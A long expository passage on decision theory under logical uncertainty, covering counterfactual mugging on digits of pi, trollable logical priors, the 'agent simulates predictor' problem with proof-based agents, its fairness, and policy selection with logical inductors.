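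The principle □φ → φ determines how the agent learns. The prior gives probability 1 to an even digit conditional on "PA proves that the digit is even". More generally, conditional on PA proving that exactly one of several statements is true, their probabilities add up to 1. The agent learns mathematics by conditioning on there being a proof, and its earlier self already expected to update this way. If a world barely interacts with impossible ones, a policy chosen from the original prior should therefore be close to what an ordinary agent would do after finding the proof, which is what the plain bet requires. The mugging involves an impossible world, so the original weights still matter there. The agent also treats a proof from another computer as it would its own, provided it knows that the computer uses the same logic.

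The post only sketches the decision theory, in which the agent looks for the program with the highest expected payoff under the prior. It also leaves open whether the probabilities converge as proofs accumulate. A sequel, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that they may not converge, and that someone who chooses which true theorems to reveal can manipulate them.

Suppose an agent is uncertain about a statement x and has not yet seen a proof of a theorem t. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". When the agent learns this implication, it rules out every possibility where x is true and t is false. The odds on x go from P(x)/P(¬x) to P(x ∧ t)/P(¬x), so they fall by at least half if t seemed at most 50% likely given x.

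A suitable t always exists, because otherwise, given x, every theorem would be more than 50% likely and every statement that PA refutes would be less than 50% likely. Calculating these probabilities would then separate theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do. So a "troll" can repeat the procedure until the probability of x is as low as it likes, or use a mirror-image procedure to raise it, without lying. In this simple version of the argument, the agent conditions on the theorem itself. Conditioning on the theorem's provability, as the GLS agent does, changes which statements are vulnerable but does not remove the problem.

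A real mathematician may similarly find the axiom of choice less plausible after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. The agent's own search for proofs could mislead it in the same way, even if nobody intends to mislead it. An agent that considered why someone was showing it these theorems might resist, but the post has no good model of that.

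A note added later reports a way around the result. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* calls the Eisenstat prior, a modification of an earlier prior that sampled sentences, "a rather fundamental advance". An agent may therefore be able to learn from proofs by conditioning without being so easy to manipulate. It would still need an account of what would happen if it acted differently, because the XOR problem affects any joint distribution.

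### Averaging over many digits

Abram Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) starts by assuming a solution to that problem, a trustworthy way to determine what payoff the agent would have received under another strategy. Even so, an agent that knows the digit is even will correctly conclude that paying loses $100. A good account of counterfactuals should not suggest that the digit might turn out odd if the agent paid.

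To solve this, Demski treats each decision as one of an infinite sequence. Suppose the predictor plays the game with successive digits of pi, and half of them are even. Always paying then earns $4,950 per game on average, and always refusing earns nothing. The agent keeps a running average of what each of finitely many strategies would have earned so far. It switches only if another strategy's average exceeds its current one's by more than a small margin ε, which prevents it from switching back and forth forever. Demski proves that if each average approaches a limit, and the effects of early mistakes eventually become negligible, the agent's average ends up within ε of the best strategy's.

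The agent behaves as if it did not know which game in the sequence it was playing, and does not have to pretend that it cannot calculate the digit. In the discussion of Dai's problem, someone had already argued that the agent should pay because about half of all logical coins land heads, but conceded that bringing in other games was cheating. Another participant objected that this changed the question, because the original problem concerned only one digit.

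Demski's agent makes the cheat explicit, and its answer depends on the sequence. If the sequence includes only the even digits, always paying loses $100 every time, so the agent learns to refuse. The predictor and the digit may be the same as before, with only the sequence containing the game changed. Demski compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior. He suggests preferring the broader sequence in the absence of other information, but he does not expect to find a universal one. The method also fails if an early decision has permanent effects, because the agent ignores them when it chooses.

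## An agent that can simulate its predictor

An agent can forfeit the million in Newcomb's problem by calculating the prediction, just as it can forfeit the reward in the mugging on a digit of pi by calculating the digit. Gary Drescher proposed this case, known as "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010, having distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others were discussing. Slepnev published it with a formal version in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

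Drescher's problem has the usual boxes and payoffs, but its predictor has modest computing power. It predicts from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute, without running the agent's program. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full detail.

The agent runs this simulation and learns the prediction before it chooses. It then assigns the prediction probability one, which stays the same whatever action the agent conditions on. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, whichever prediction the simulation showed. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, because it only has to know that the agent will learn the prediction and then take both boxes. So it leaves box B empty, as the agent's simulation correctly shows, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent too slow to finish the simulation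 might have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

### How a short argument predicts a long calculation

In the world program for the original problem, the prediction was a call to agent(), so it could not differ from the choice. Here the predictor is a separate program:

```
def world():
    box_b = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
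```

The function predictor() searches for proofs about what agent() returns. In Slepnev's version, the agent generates all proofs up to some length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor generates all proofs up to a much smaller length N, and if it proves what the agent will do, it fills or empties box B accordingly. The predictor's theory has an extra axiom stating that the agent's theory is consistent. The predictor can then use the following argument.

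1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that box B holds X dollars, for some X.
2. It will therefore also prove that one-boxing leads to X and two-boxing leads to X + 1,000.
3. If it one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof, which shows that one-boxing leads to more than X + 1,000.
4. But if it really one-boxes, those proofs give the actual payoff two different values, so its theory is inconsistent.
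5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

The predictor can predict a far more powerful agent because it reasons about every possible result of the agent's long calculation at once, without working out X.

A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* noticed that the description doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. Patrick LaVictoire later worked out two versions that specify this. In both, the predictor leaves box B empty unless it proves that the agent one-boxes.

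### Arithmetic against set theory

LaVictoire's versions use PA and a stronger theory, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the usual foundation for mathematics. ZFC proves everything PA proves, and also proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the natural numbers is true. PA cannot prove its own soundness, since it would then prove its own consistency.

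One party gets the stronger axioms and the other gets the longer search:

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length |
| Predictor searches | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent in both versions uses proof-based UDT. It lists the outcomes in the order $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0, and it two-boxes if it finds no proof at all.

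Both results depend on a lemma about programs that ZFC can quickly prove will stop within a certain number of steps. If S is a statement about what such a program returns, then ZFC has a short proof of S ↔ □S, where □S again means that PA proves S. The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The left-to-right direction holds because PA can verify a halting program's run step by step and so prove what it returns. The PA proof may be astronomically long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists, and a bound on the number of steps is enough for that.

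Let A again mean "the agent takes only box B". In the first version, the lemma applies to the agent, whose search is limited. ZFC therefore has a short proof of A ↔ □A.

The agent first looks for a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would two-box. A PA proof could establish this by tracing the agent's steps, and the predictor would find that proof and leave box B empty. The payoff would then be $1,000, so ZFC would both prove and refute the statement that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If ZFC is consistent, it has no proof of that statement. The agent also finds no proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 or that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000, because neither outcome is possible.

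The agent then looks for a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. By the lemma, if the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does, so the predictor finds this proof and fills the box. This argument is short, so if N is large enough, the agent finds it and one-boxes, and the box is full.

This agent relies on a general proof that the predictor will predict its choice correctly. It can't calculate what is in box B because its own search is limited and the predictor's is not.

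### The second case, line by line

In the second version, the predictor has the limited search, so the lemma applies to the predictor. Let P mean "the predictor fills box B". ZFC has short proofs of P ↔ □P and of ¬P ↔ □¬P. The predictor can use these proofs to reason about the agent.

1. Suppose P. Then PA proves that the box is full, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000.
2. That is the first payoff on the agent's list, so the agent acts on a proof about it. PA is sound, so the action it takes really pays $1,001,000. Only two-boxing can pay that, so the agent two-boxes.
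3. Now suppose ¬P. Then PA proves that the box is empty, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000.
4. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, because PA is sound and an empty box B leaves nothing higher to win. It therefore stops at $1,000, which only two-boxing pays. Again the agent two-boxes.
5. So the agent two-boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof within its limit and leaves box B empty.
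6. The agent's search turns up a proof that box B is empty, and it takes both boxes for $1,000.

The agent makes no miscalculation in the fourth step. Every statement it proves is true, including "if the agent one-boxes, the payoff is $0", which is true because the box is empty and because the agent doesn't one-box. The predictor is also correct. The two versions differ in which party can finish calculating what the other does, and the agent is worse off when it can finish.

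LaVictoire's *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, tests whether the result depends on the particular limits by removing every limit on proof length. A second-level oracle can determine whether a program stops even when the program consults an ordinary halting oracle.

Whichever of the agent and the predictor has the second-level oracle uses an enlarged version of PA. Its extra axioms are all the true statements of the form "every number n has property φ", where a finite calculation can check whether a given n has φ. The consistency of PA is one of these axioms, because it amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Finding out what the enlarged theory proves requires a second-level oracle.

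A version of the lemma holds here as well. For any statement φ built from statements of this form with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if the enlarged PA proves it. If φ is true, the enlarged PA proves it, because each true general claim in φ is already an axiom and each false one can be disproved by checking a counterexample. The converse holds because ZFC proves that the enlarged PA is sound. The lemma applies to statements about which action the agent takes, because the action depends only on which proofs exist.

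The two results are the same as before. If the agent has a halting oracle for ZFC and the predictor has a second-level oracle for the enlarged PA, the agent one-boxes and gets the million. If they swap oracles, the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes whatever the prediction is, and box B stays empty. The failure persists even when both parties have infinite resources of unequal strength, so it isn't caused by a proof being slightly too long.

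### A policy for each prediction

An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it chooses a policy before it sees the coin. One might expect it to treat the prediction the same way. If the simulation's result were an observation, the agent would have four policies: always one-box, always two-box, do what the predictor forecast, or do the opposite. The first two are easy to predict, but under the other two the agent's action depends on the prediction itself. Let x be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing when the agent follows the third policy, and y the probability when it follows the fourth.

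| Policy | Chance of a one-boxing forecast | Payoff if x = y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One-box after either forecast | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box after either forecast | 0 | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | x | $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | y | $0 |

If x and y are zero, which seems the natural reading of Drescher's problem, the agent should one-box whatever its simulation shows. It should even be disposed to take only box B when B is empty, because an agent with that disposition never finds B empty.

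Proof-based UDT can't reach this answer in LaVictoire's second version, because the prediction is a theorem of the agent's theory rather than an input to the agent. The agent can prove that the box is empty while it is still evaluating policies, so the policy in the first row provably leads to $0. The same thing happened with the digit of pi, where choosing a policy in advance protected the agent only from information it observed, and the agent could calculate the digit.

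A logical prior that left the prediction uncertain would help, but the agent would also need to know how its policy affects the prediction. A weak predictor reads the agent's code and understands only some of it. If the code is just "return 1", the ZFC predictor immediately proves that the agent one-boxes, and fills the box. Another program might simulate the predictor, reason at length about the result and then one-box. It has the same policy, but the predictor may be unable to prove that it one-boxes, and will then leave the box empty.

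The program model cannot describe this difference as a consequence of the agent's choice. It specifies which proofs each party can find, and the agent's search then runs to its end. The agent's evaluation does not represent the payoff it loses by proving more, or how its reasoning will look to an observer with fewer resources. The agent evaluates only the choice between one box and two, and by the time it chooses, it has already done the calculation that costs it the million.

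### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

The agent in LaVictoire's second version has a possible defence for taking both boxes. It reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. As far as PA can show, ZFC might prove falsehoods, and a predictor that relies on ZFC might be wrong. Anyone who thinks a prediction has nothing to do with their choice should take both boxes.

However, the agent's conditionals do not look like those of an agent that is merely unsure about the predictor. PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000. An unsure agent would probably prove neither.

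Trusting the predictor's axioms more would not help the agent either. Even if we add the consistency of ZFC, or any other true axioms, to the agent's theory, it can still follow the predictor's search to its end, so it still proves what box B contains and takes both boxes. A predictor whose proofs are all correct will therefore never prove that this agent one-boxes, so box B stays empty and the agent loses the million.

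A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* made a related complaint that Slepnev's version unfairly gives the predictor an axiom about the agent's consistency but gives the agent none about the predictor's. The commenter also noted that the two theories can't each have an axiom stating that the other is consistent. If they did, the agent's theory could prove that any inconsistency in itself would be provable in the predictor's theory, which would then be inconsistent too. Together with its axiom that the predictor's theory is consistent, this would let the agent's theory prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

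We could instead remove the predictor's axiom, but then the predictor would probably prove nothing about the agent. Under LaVictoire's default, box B would still be empty. If the default were to fill the box, the agent would take both boxes and get $1,001,000, but only because the predictor had failed to predict its choice.

Others deny that the prediction depends on the agent at all. According to one participant in the early discussions, the predictor in this problem might as well be a rock with "two-boxes" written on it. On this view, two-boxing is correct against a rock, and the agent loses only because the problem stipulates a rock with the wrong inscription. A human who could win by one-boxing is not a counterexample, because the human would face a rock with a different inscription, which is a different decision problem.

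This argument is unconvincing because the inscription isn't arbitrary. The predictor is one fixed program that reads the code of whichever agent it faces. It returns "two-boxes" because it has inferred that an agent of this design will simulate it and then take both boxes, and it returns "one-boxes" for simpler agents that one-box. Drescher accepted that the prediction doesn't depend on the choice in UDT's sense of "depend", but he questioned whether that is the right sense to use in making decisions. He observed that one can't settle this by appealing to UDT's own verdict. His opponent replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might be strong enough to cover this case too.

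The dispute is easier to settle by considering a programmer who has to submit an agent and knows what the predictor does. She would submit one that one-boxes and that the predictor can understand. An agent that follows proof-based UDT would want to replace itself with that program if it heard about the problem before simulating the predictor, so it is not reflectively consistent. After the simulation, it would gain nothing from the change. Defending two-boxing is therefore like defending a refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging, except that the two-boxing agent would actually have received the million if it had been built differently.

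### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory does well on every problem, since a problem could penalize every agent that doesn't choose actions alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it chooses. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem*, Chris Leong suspects that Drescher's problem fails this test. The predictor can understand only agents below some level of complexity, so two agents that both one-box may receive different amounts.

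A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* went further and called the problem ill-posed. In his framework, a world is a function from strategies to outcomes, and a decision theory takes a world and picks a strategy. A predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the agent's strategy but not its decision theory. This excludes Drescher's problem only by definition, even though people can write programs that read other programs' code and understand part of it.

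Provability logic allows a more precise test, by which a problem is provably fair if the logic proves that any two agents with the same action get the same outcome. For any such problem, adding certain true axioms to PA lets proof-based UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. A participant in Leong's discussion said he had defined three classes of fair problems: single-player games described by a tree of possible moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He thought that Drescher's problem fitted none of them, and that nobody had yet defined a suitable class for programs without oracles.

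An agent can fail even on a problem that is fair in this sense. For every decision theory written in provability logic, one can construct a fair problem that contains a copy of the theory. Any agent that acts differently from the copy gets the best outcome, and any agent that acts the same gets the second-best. The payoff depends only on the action, but the copied theory always gets the second-best outcome. It could do better if someone told it what its copy does, so it fails because it can't calculate enough, whereas the agent in Drescher's problem fails because it can calculate enough to simulate its predictor.

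When problems reward what is provable about an agent, even very simple ones can conflict. Consider two problems in which an agent either takes an action *a* or doesn't. The agent wins the first if PA proves that it takes *a*, and wins the second if PA proves that it does not. An agent that always takes *a* wins the first and one that never takes *a* wins the second, but no agent written in provability logic wins both.

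The reason is that such an agent's formulas refer to the world only inside a □. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every □ would be true and the agent would act the same way in both problems. PA can prove this conditional. If the agent won both problems, PA would also prove that the agent acts differently in the two. PA would then prove its own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

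This seems to support Leong's intuition that an agent can do well on problems like Drescher's only by doing badly on others. A commenter offered a general argument against that intuition. If one theory does well on such problems and another does well on the rest, an agent could do well on both kinds by using a third theory, which is to identify the kind of problem it faces and then follow whichever of the two theories is better for it.

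The commenter's argument works for the pair of problems about a if the agent is an ordinary program. Such an agent can read the problem's text, identify which of the two it faces, and act accordingly, and PA can easily prove what it does. Agents in provability logic can't do this because they have no access to the text. Drescher's problem is harder because the agent has to recognise the problem before simulating the predictor, using reasoning that the predictor can follow. The argument shows that good performance on both kinds of problem isn't ruled out, but it doesn't supply an agent that achieves it.

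Other participants in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem* preferred to drop the question of fairness. One thought it enough that the problem captures something about real-world bargaining, where one party often knows that the other can work out its position. Leong answered that the real world can be unfair too, and that in some games being too rational gives other players a reason to eliminate you. Another participant defended fairness by imagining a long series of such problems, in which a predictor that uses logical induction eventually learns how the agent behaves, whatever its source code. Only the agent's policy matters in such a series, but this doesn't make a single encounter fair.

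### Proofs that mention their own length

Readers of Slepnev's version also looked for ways to repair the agent. One asked what would happen if it proved that relying on any proof longer than N brings only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this but could not respond to it. The harm comes from acting on the long proof rather than generating it, and the agent has no rule for ignoring a proof it has found.

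The same reader suggested that proofs could use their own length as a premise, so that the payoff of an action would depend on how the agent had justified it. Both the agent and the predictor could prove that decisions based on very long proofs bring $1,000 or nothing. The agent would then prefer a shorter proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, which the predictor could also find. Another reader thought Löb's theorem might supply such a proof, but offered only a sketch.

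A short proof would not be enough for the agent as Slepnev defined it, because that agent examines every proof up to length M before it acts. Suppose it found a short proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and the predictor filled the box because of that proof. The agent would keep searching, simulate the predictor, prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and take both boxes. So if the predictor's theory is sound, it could never have proved that the agent one-boxes. For the repair to work, the agent must also stop searching after the short proof or disregard what it finds later.

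Another proposal was meant to restore the link between choice and prediction. Before considering payoffs, the agent searches the world program for other functions that provably return the same value as itself. It replaces each of these with the action it is considering and runs the result. If it can prove that the predictor's forecast equals its own choice, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, as in the original problem, and one-boxes. Its proposer believed that the agent could do this even after simulating the predictor, and that a weak predictor could follow the same argument.

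Slepnev's agent only needs to know what the world program returns, but this one has to recognise the prediction inside the program, and an obfuscated program might not contain it as a separate function. We can avoid that by letting the agent search for any formula that provably gives the world's payoff in terms of its action. But there are many such formulas, and one might be "the payoff is $1,000, whatever the agent does". An agent that found this formula first would have no reason to prefer either action, and it might two-box by default. The predictor would then have been right to leave box B empty, and the payoff would be $1,000, so the formula would be true because the agent had relied on it.

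Nesov suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small fraction of its computing power and without simulating the predictor, so that the predictor had a chance to work out the decision. Slepnev thought this might lead to a good solution but did not know how to formalise it in general.

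## Fixing a policy early, and learning over repeated rounds

Nesov suggested that the agent in Drescher's problem could decide quickly, before it simulated the predictor. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a general rule of this kind, using the simulated betting market of logical induction. The agent pauses the market early, chooses a policy based on the prices at that point, and then lets the market continue. The policy determines what the agent does with the later prices.

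### Choosing by early prices

Let Pₙ be the market's prices after n steps. An agent with time for n steps chooses its policy after only f(n) steps, where f grows much more slowly than n. Demski mentions log n as a possibility. With logarithms to base 2, an agent with time for a million steps would choose after about 20. A policy here is a program that takes Pₙ as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy p that maximises

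E[U | the agent's policy is p],

where U is the payoff and E is the expected value according to the early prices. The number n may be too long for the early market to trade in statements about it. The agent therefore estimates the payoff for an unspecified problem x with f(x) = f(n), and leaves it to the policy to look at the real n later.

On rare rounds that the early market cannot predict, the agent picks a policy at random. These experiments protect the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because it sometimes takes the $10 bill and learns to prefer it.

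In the mugging on a digit of pi, suppose the digit takes far more than f(n) steps to calculate. The early prices give a 50% chance that it is even, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and the agent adopts it. When later prices show that the digit is even, the agent is already committed. In the plain bet, the agent can adopt the policy of looking up the later price of "the digit is odd" and accepting only if that price is high. This policy is worth $5,000, so the agent passes both tests that the MIRI workshop set. Paul Christiano asked how the proposal differed from UDT2, in which an agent chooses the next program to run. Demski answered that UDT2 had no precise definition, and that his agent is only mostly updateless, with f controlling the degree.

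The rule also works against a slow predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the same kind of market for g(n) steps, fewer than n but many more than f(n). An agent that waits for its market's final prices does badly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes one that can take 5 or 10 and gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take 5. Whichever it usually takes, it learns from rare experiments that 10 yields more than 5, so it settles on 10 and loses the reward. Demski's agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, and the predictor has time to repeat that choice and respond to it. The early market's prices can therefore reflect that a policy of one-boxing goes with a full box.

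The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent should one-box with a probability just above that. At 96%, the agent expects $1,000,000 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 × q, where q is the probability of one-boxing, the agent should always one-box.

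LaVictoire's proofs gave one party stronger axioms and the other a longer search. Demski needs only a difference in computing time, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. An agent that searches for proofs would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to follow its decision, but late enough to have verified that the predictor makes no mistakes. Probably no proof length allows both.

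Demski also considers XOR blackmail, where EDT does badly. A predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. An agent that pays gets the letter only when there is no disaster, so the letter is good news. But an agent that refuses suffers disasters just as often and keeps its money. The early prices assign both policies the same chance of disaster, so an agent that judges by them refuses.

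### Too early or too late

It is hard to choose f. If the agent can calculate the digit within f(n) steps, it knows the parity when it picks its policy, and it refuses to pay. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay on easier digits, but the agent then has less information when it chooses. Logical induction guarantees good prices only in the long run, so the prices after 20 steps, or after 20,000, may be absurd. The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the critical fact. Demski, who calls his method "a dirty trick", has no principled way to find that interval.

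Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent look for muggings and slow predictors at the very start and decide then how to treat them. Demski replied that the market's initial prices are too poor for the agent to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier market, at step f(f(n)), to decide how to use the prices at step f(n). According to Martín Soto, each added level gives more protection against learning too much but leaves the first decision to a less sophisticated market. He thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because the agent can choose before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much. Only an agent that already knew which information to use could always stop at the right moment.

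Soto's argument rules out a function f that suits every problem. An f might still do well on the problems an agent is likely to face, and Soto recommends studying those instead of looking for a general theorem. But nobody has proposed such an f and shown that it works.

Slowing f down does not help with Troll Bridge. In Demski's version, the agent gets 5 for staying off the bridge, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll does so exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. If the early market had a proof that crossing leads to 0, the agent would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to 0. As long as f keeps growing, the early market eventually finds the proof. Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth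 wanted to cross. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if prices jump to certainty on proved statements, but he agreed that someone should check.

The agent also cannot reconsider its policy after step f(n). It might avoid wanting a different one, since its policy can use later prices to estimate what a rival policy would do and then copy it. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* conjectures a result of this kind for policies that run quickly. This would make the agent stable, but would not let it keep thinking about which policy is best.

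Demski draws a lesson about counterpossibles from the method. Someone looking at Newcomb's problem from outside can substitute one agent for another and see how the payoff changes. An agent that has already calculated its action and the prediction can't, because for it the facts are settled. If it returns to an earlier stage of its own reasoning, it recovers something like the outsider's view, and ordinary conditional probabilities are enough. But each earlier stage gives a slightly different view of what depends on the choice, and none is the correct one.

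### Gains for oneself and gains for someone else

Policy selection handles the slow predictor and counterfactual mugging in the same way, but *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski 2018) argues that they differ. Against a slow predictor, an agent that decides from its earlier standpoint ends up richer itself, which Demski calls all-upside updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes exists. Demski calls this mixed-upside updatelessness, because its value depends entirely on the prior.

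A commenter objected that the gains go to another possible self in both cases. An agent that sees an empty box B and still takes only B gets nothing, but its choice makes its own situation impossible, whereas an agent that sees tails in the mugging exists whatever it does. Demski accepted this and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. Committing to one-boxing rules out bad situations and is an improvement whatever the odds, while committing to pay in the mugging is a gamble. He suggests that a theory might use one mechanism with firm guarantees for the cases with no downside and a messier compromise for the rest.

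Another reply argued that reflective consistency rules out such a division. If someone offers to turn an agent into one that will pay in tomorrow's mugging, ordinary expected utility favours accepting, so agents that are not fully updateless won't stay that way. Demski answered that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty may be incompatible. His example is a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, where the agent could use any number of quick tests before it decides.

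Those tests can change the agent's decision more than once. Suppose a predictor asks for $100 because a random 100-digit number is composite, and would have paid $10,000 if it were prime. About one such number in 230 is prime, so the policy of paying is worth about −$56. If the agent first notices that the number is odd, the chance that it is prime doubles and the value of paying rises to about −$12. If the agent also notices that the number isn't divisible by 3, paying is worth about $32. A full test then shows that the number is composite, and paying is worth −$100. The agent therefore pays if it decides just after checking divisibility by 3, but refuses if it decides earlier or after the full test.

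### Slepnev's three lengths of proof

In the same discussion, Slepnev offered a more precise model of the mugging. The agent searches for short proofs, and the predictor searches for medium-length proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof settles the logical coin. If the coin is true, the agent can pay $100. If it is false, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it finds a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays". For each choice, the agent looks for a proof of what it would receive if the coin were true and what it would receive if the coin were false, then adds the two amounts.

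1. A short proof shows that paying brings −$100 if the coin is true and $10,000 if it is false, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could bring more only if the predictor rewarded an agent that refuses. It would then need a medium proof that the agent pays if the coin is true.
3. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses.
4. Together, the two would give a medium proof that the coin is false, which the set-up rules out.
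5. So the agent pays.

Slepnev did not regard this as a success. We know that the coin is hard to settle, but the agent cannot prove it. For all the agent can prove, there might be a medium proof that the coin is false. In that case, "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, because its "if" part could be refuted, and the predictor would reward them all. The agent therefore can't determine what refusing is worth, and it pays only because it has no estimate to compare with $9,900.

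Demski replied that an inductor could guess from experience, or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that a coin is hard to compute. Slepnev agreed that this might be enough, and proposed that the agent spend a short, fixed time using the inductor's estimates to choose a successor program, then run that program. The successor would calculate the digit in a plain bet and pay in a mugging. This proposal drew the same criticism as policy selection, that after so little time the inductor's estimates could be poor and the successor terrible. Slepnev also noted that his proposal does not specify what form the successor will take, which is arguably the question decision theory is supposed to answer.

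In another exchange, one participant first argued that an agent should set its odds by modelling how the predictor chose its statement, even for a mugging on a trivial fact, such as whether the second prime number is 4. Demski objected that the agent would then give away real money for the sake of a world that only the predictor thought likely. The participant agreed that the agent shouldn't pay in that case, but pointed out that a predictor might deliberately search for complicated falsehoods. An agent that gave such statements even odds merely because it couldn't check them would lose money every time. So ignorance alone doesn't justify even odds, and an early market would also have to reflect how the predictor selects its statements.

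### Handing control to a stronger self

Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why it is much harder to fix a policy early for mathematics than for coin tosses. For coin tosses, an agent can leave its later selves a table of actions to look up. An agent that will learn mathematics can't do this, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it does not understand.

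Garrabrant compares this to a person who wants a more powerful AI to do what they want. The person is in control at first, because they design the system, but may not stay so. He argues that an agent can avoid conflict between its earlier and later selves only if a single centre of control governs all of them. This centre must be simple enough for the weakest self to follow, and the strongest self must still optimise on the centre's behalf.

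In policy selection, the prices at step f(n) are such a centre. Policy selection also makes delegation easier than Garrabrant's description suggests, because the early agent can use the later market without understanding it. Demski observes that most useful policies are short programs that use Pₙ to choose an action, for instance the one with the highest expected value. The early agent must still judge whether the later market will be reliable on the question at hand. If it judges badly, a stronger successor will carry out the resulting bad instruction more effectively.

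### Playing Newcomb's problem many times

In the standard story, someone tells the agent that the predictor is reliable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, considers this a basic mistake in how philosophers and decision theorists approach such problems. In a discussion under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she argued that how an agent chooses an action cannot be separated from how it learned its model of the world. If an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which repeats whatever has brought rewards, converges to one-boxing. The agent learns to treat taking one box as the cause of the money being there.

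This result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's experiments. If it can, every trial of two-boxing brings $1,000 and every trial of one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so the agent learns to one-box. A slow predictor can learn what the agent usually does but may miss the exceptions. If the agent usually one-boxes, a rare trial of two-boxing that the predictor misses brings $1,001,000. In the agent's record, two-boxing then appears to earn $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the agent starts to two-box regularly as a result, the predictor eventually adjusts and leaves box B empty.

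For harder problems, Kosoy uses incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent considers the payoff that each model guarantees, and its average payoff converges to at least the best guarantee of any true model. In repeated XOR blackmail, suppose the disaster is a termite infestation with probability p and cost c. In one model, the infestation occurs with probability p whatever the agent does, so refusing to pay guarantees an average of −pc per round. In another, there is no infestation whenever the agent pays. This second model fits everything that a paying agent sees, but it guarantees only −c, because the letter might not arrive. If an infestation has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, the guarantees are −$10,000 and −$1,000,000, so the agent learns to refuse.

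Counterfactual mugging is hard to handle this way, because an agent that sees only actual payments can't learn that they depend on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. If it can visibly commit beforehand, it can test whether agents that pay on tails receive money on heads. Demski worried that such an agent would commit to something stupid before it knew enough, and be stuck with it. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time. Demski suspected that choosing an expiry rule is as awkward as choosing f.

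They disagreed more about the slow predictor. Kosoy said her agent one-boxes against a predictor that learns from its past choices, but two-boxes against one that reads only its source code. She was not convinced that the source-code version is a fair problem. Demski then supposed that the agent cares little about later rounds. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and is worth $1,000,000 in the next round, so only an agent that values the next round at less than a thousandth of this one should two-box. In the last round, any agent that looks only to future rewards will two-box. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty in that round whatever happens earlier, which removes the reason to one-box in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

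Kosoy thought an agent with such preferences should two-box, since it prefers money now to more money later. Demski replied that impatience is not the issue if the agent and the predictor can both think before the first round and the predictor is likely to be right even then. In that case, an agent that predictably one-boxed would be richer immediately.

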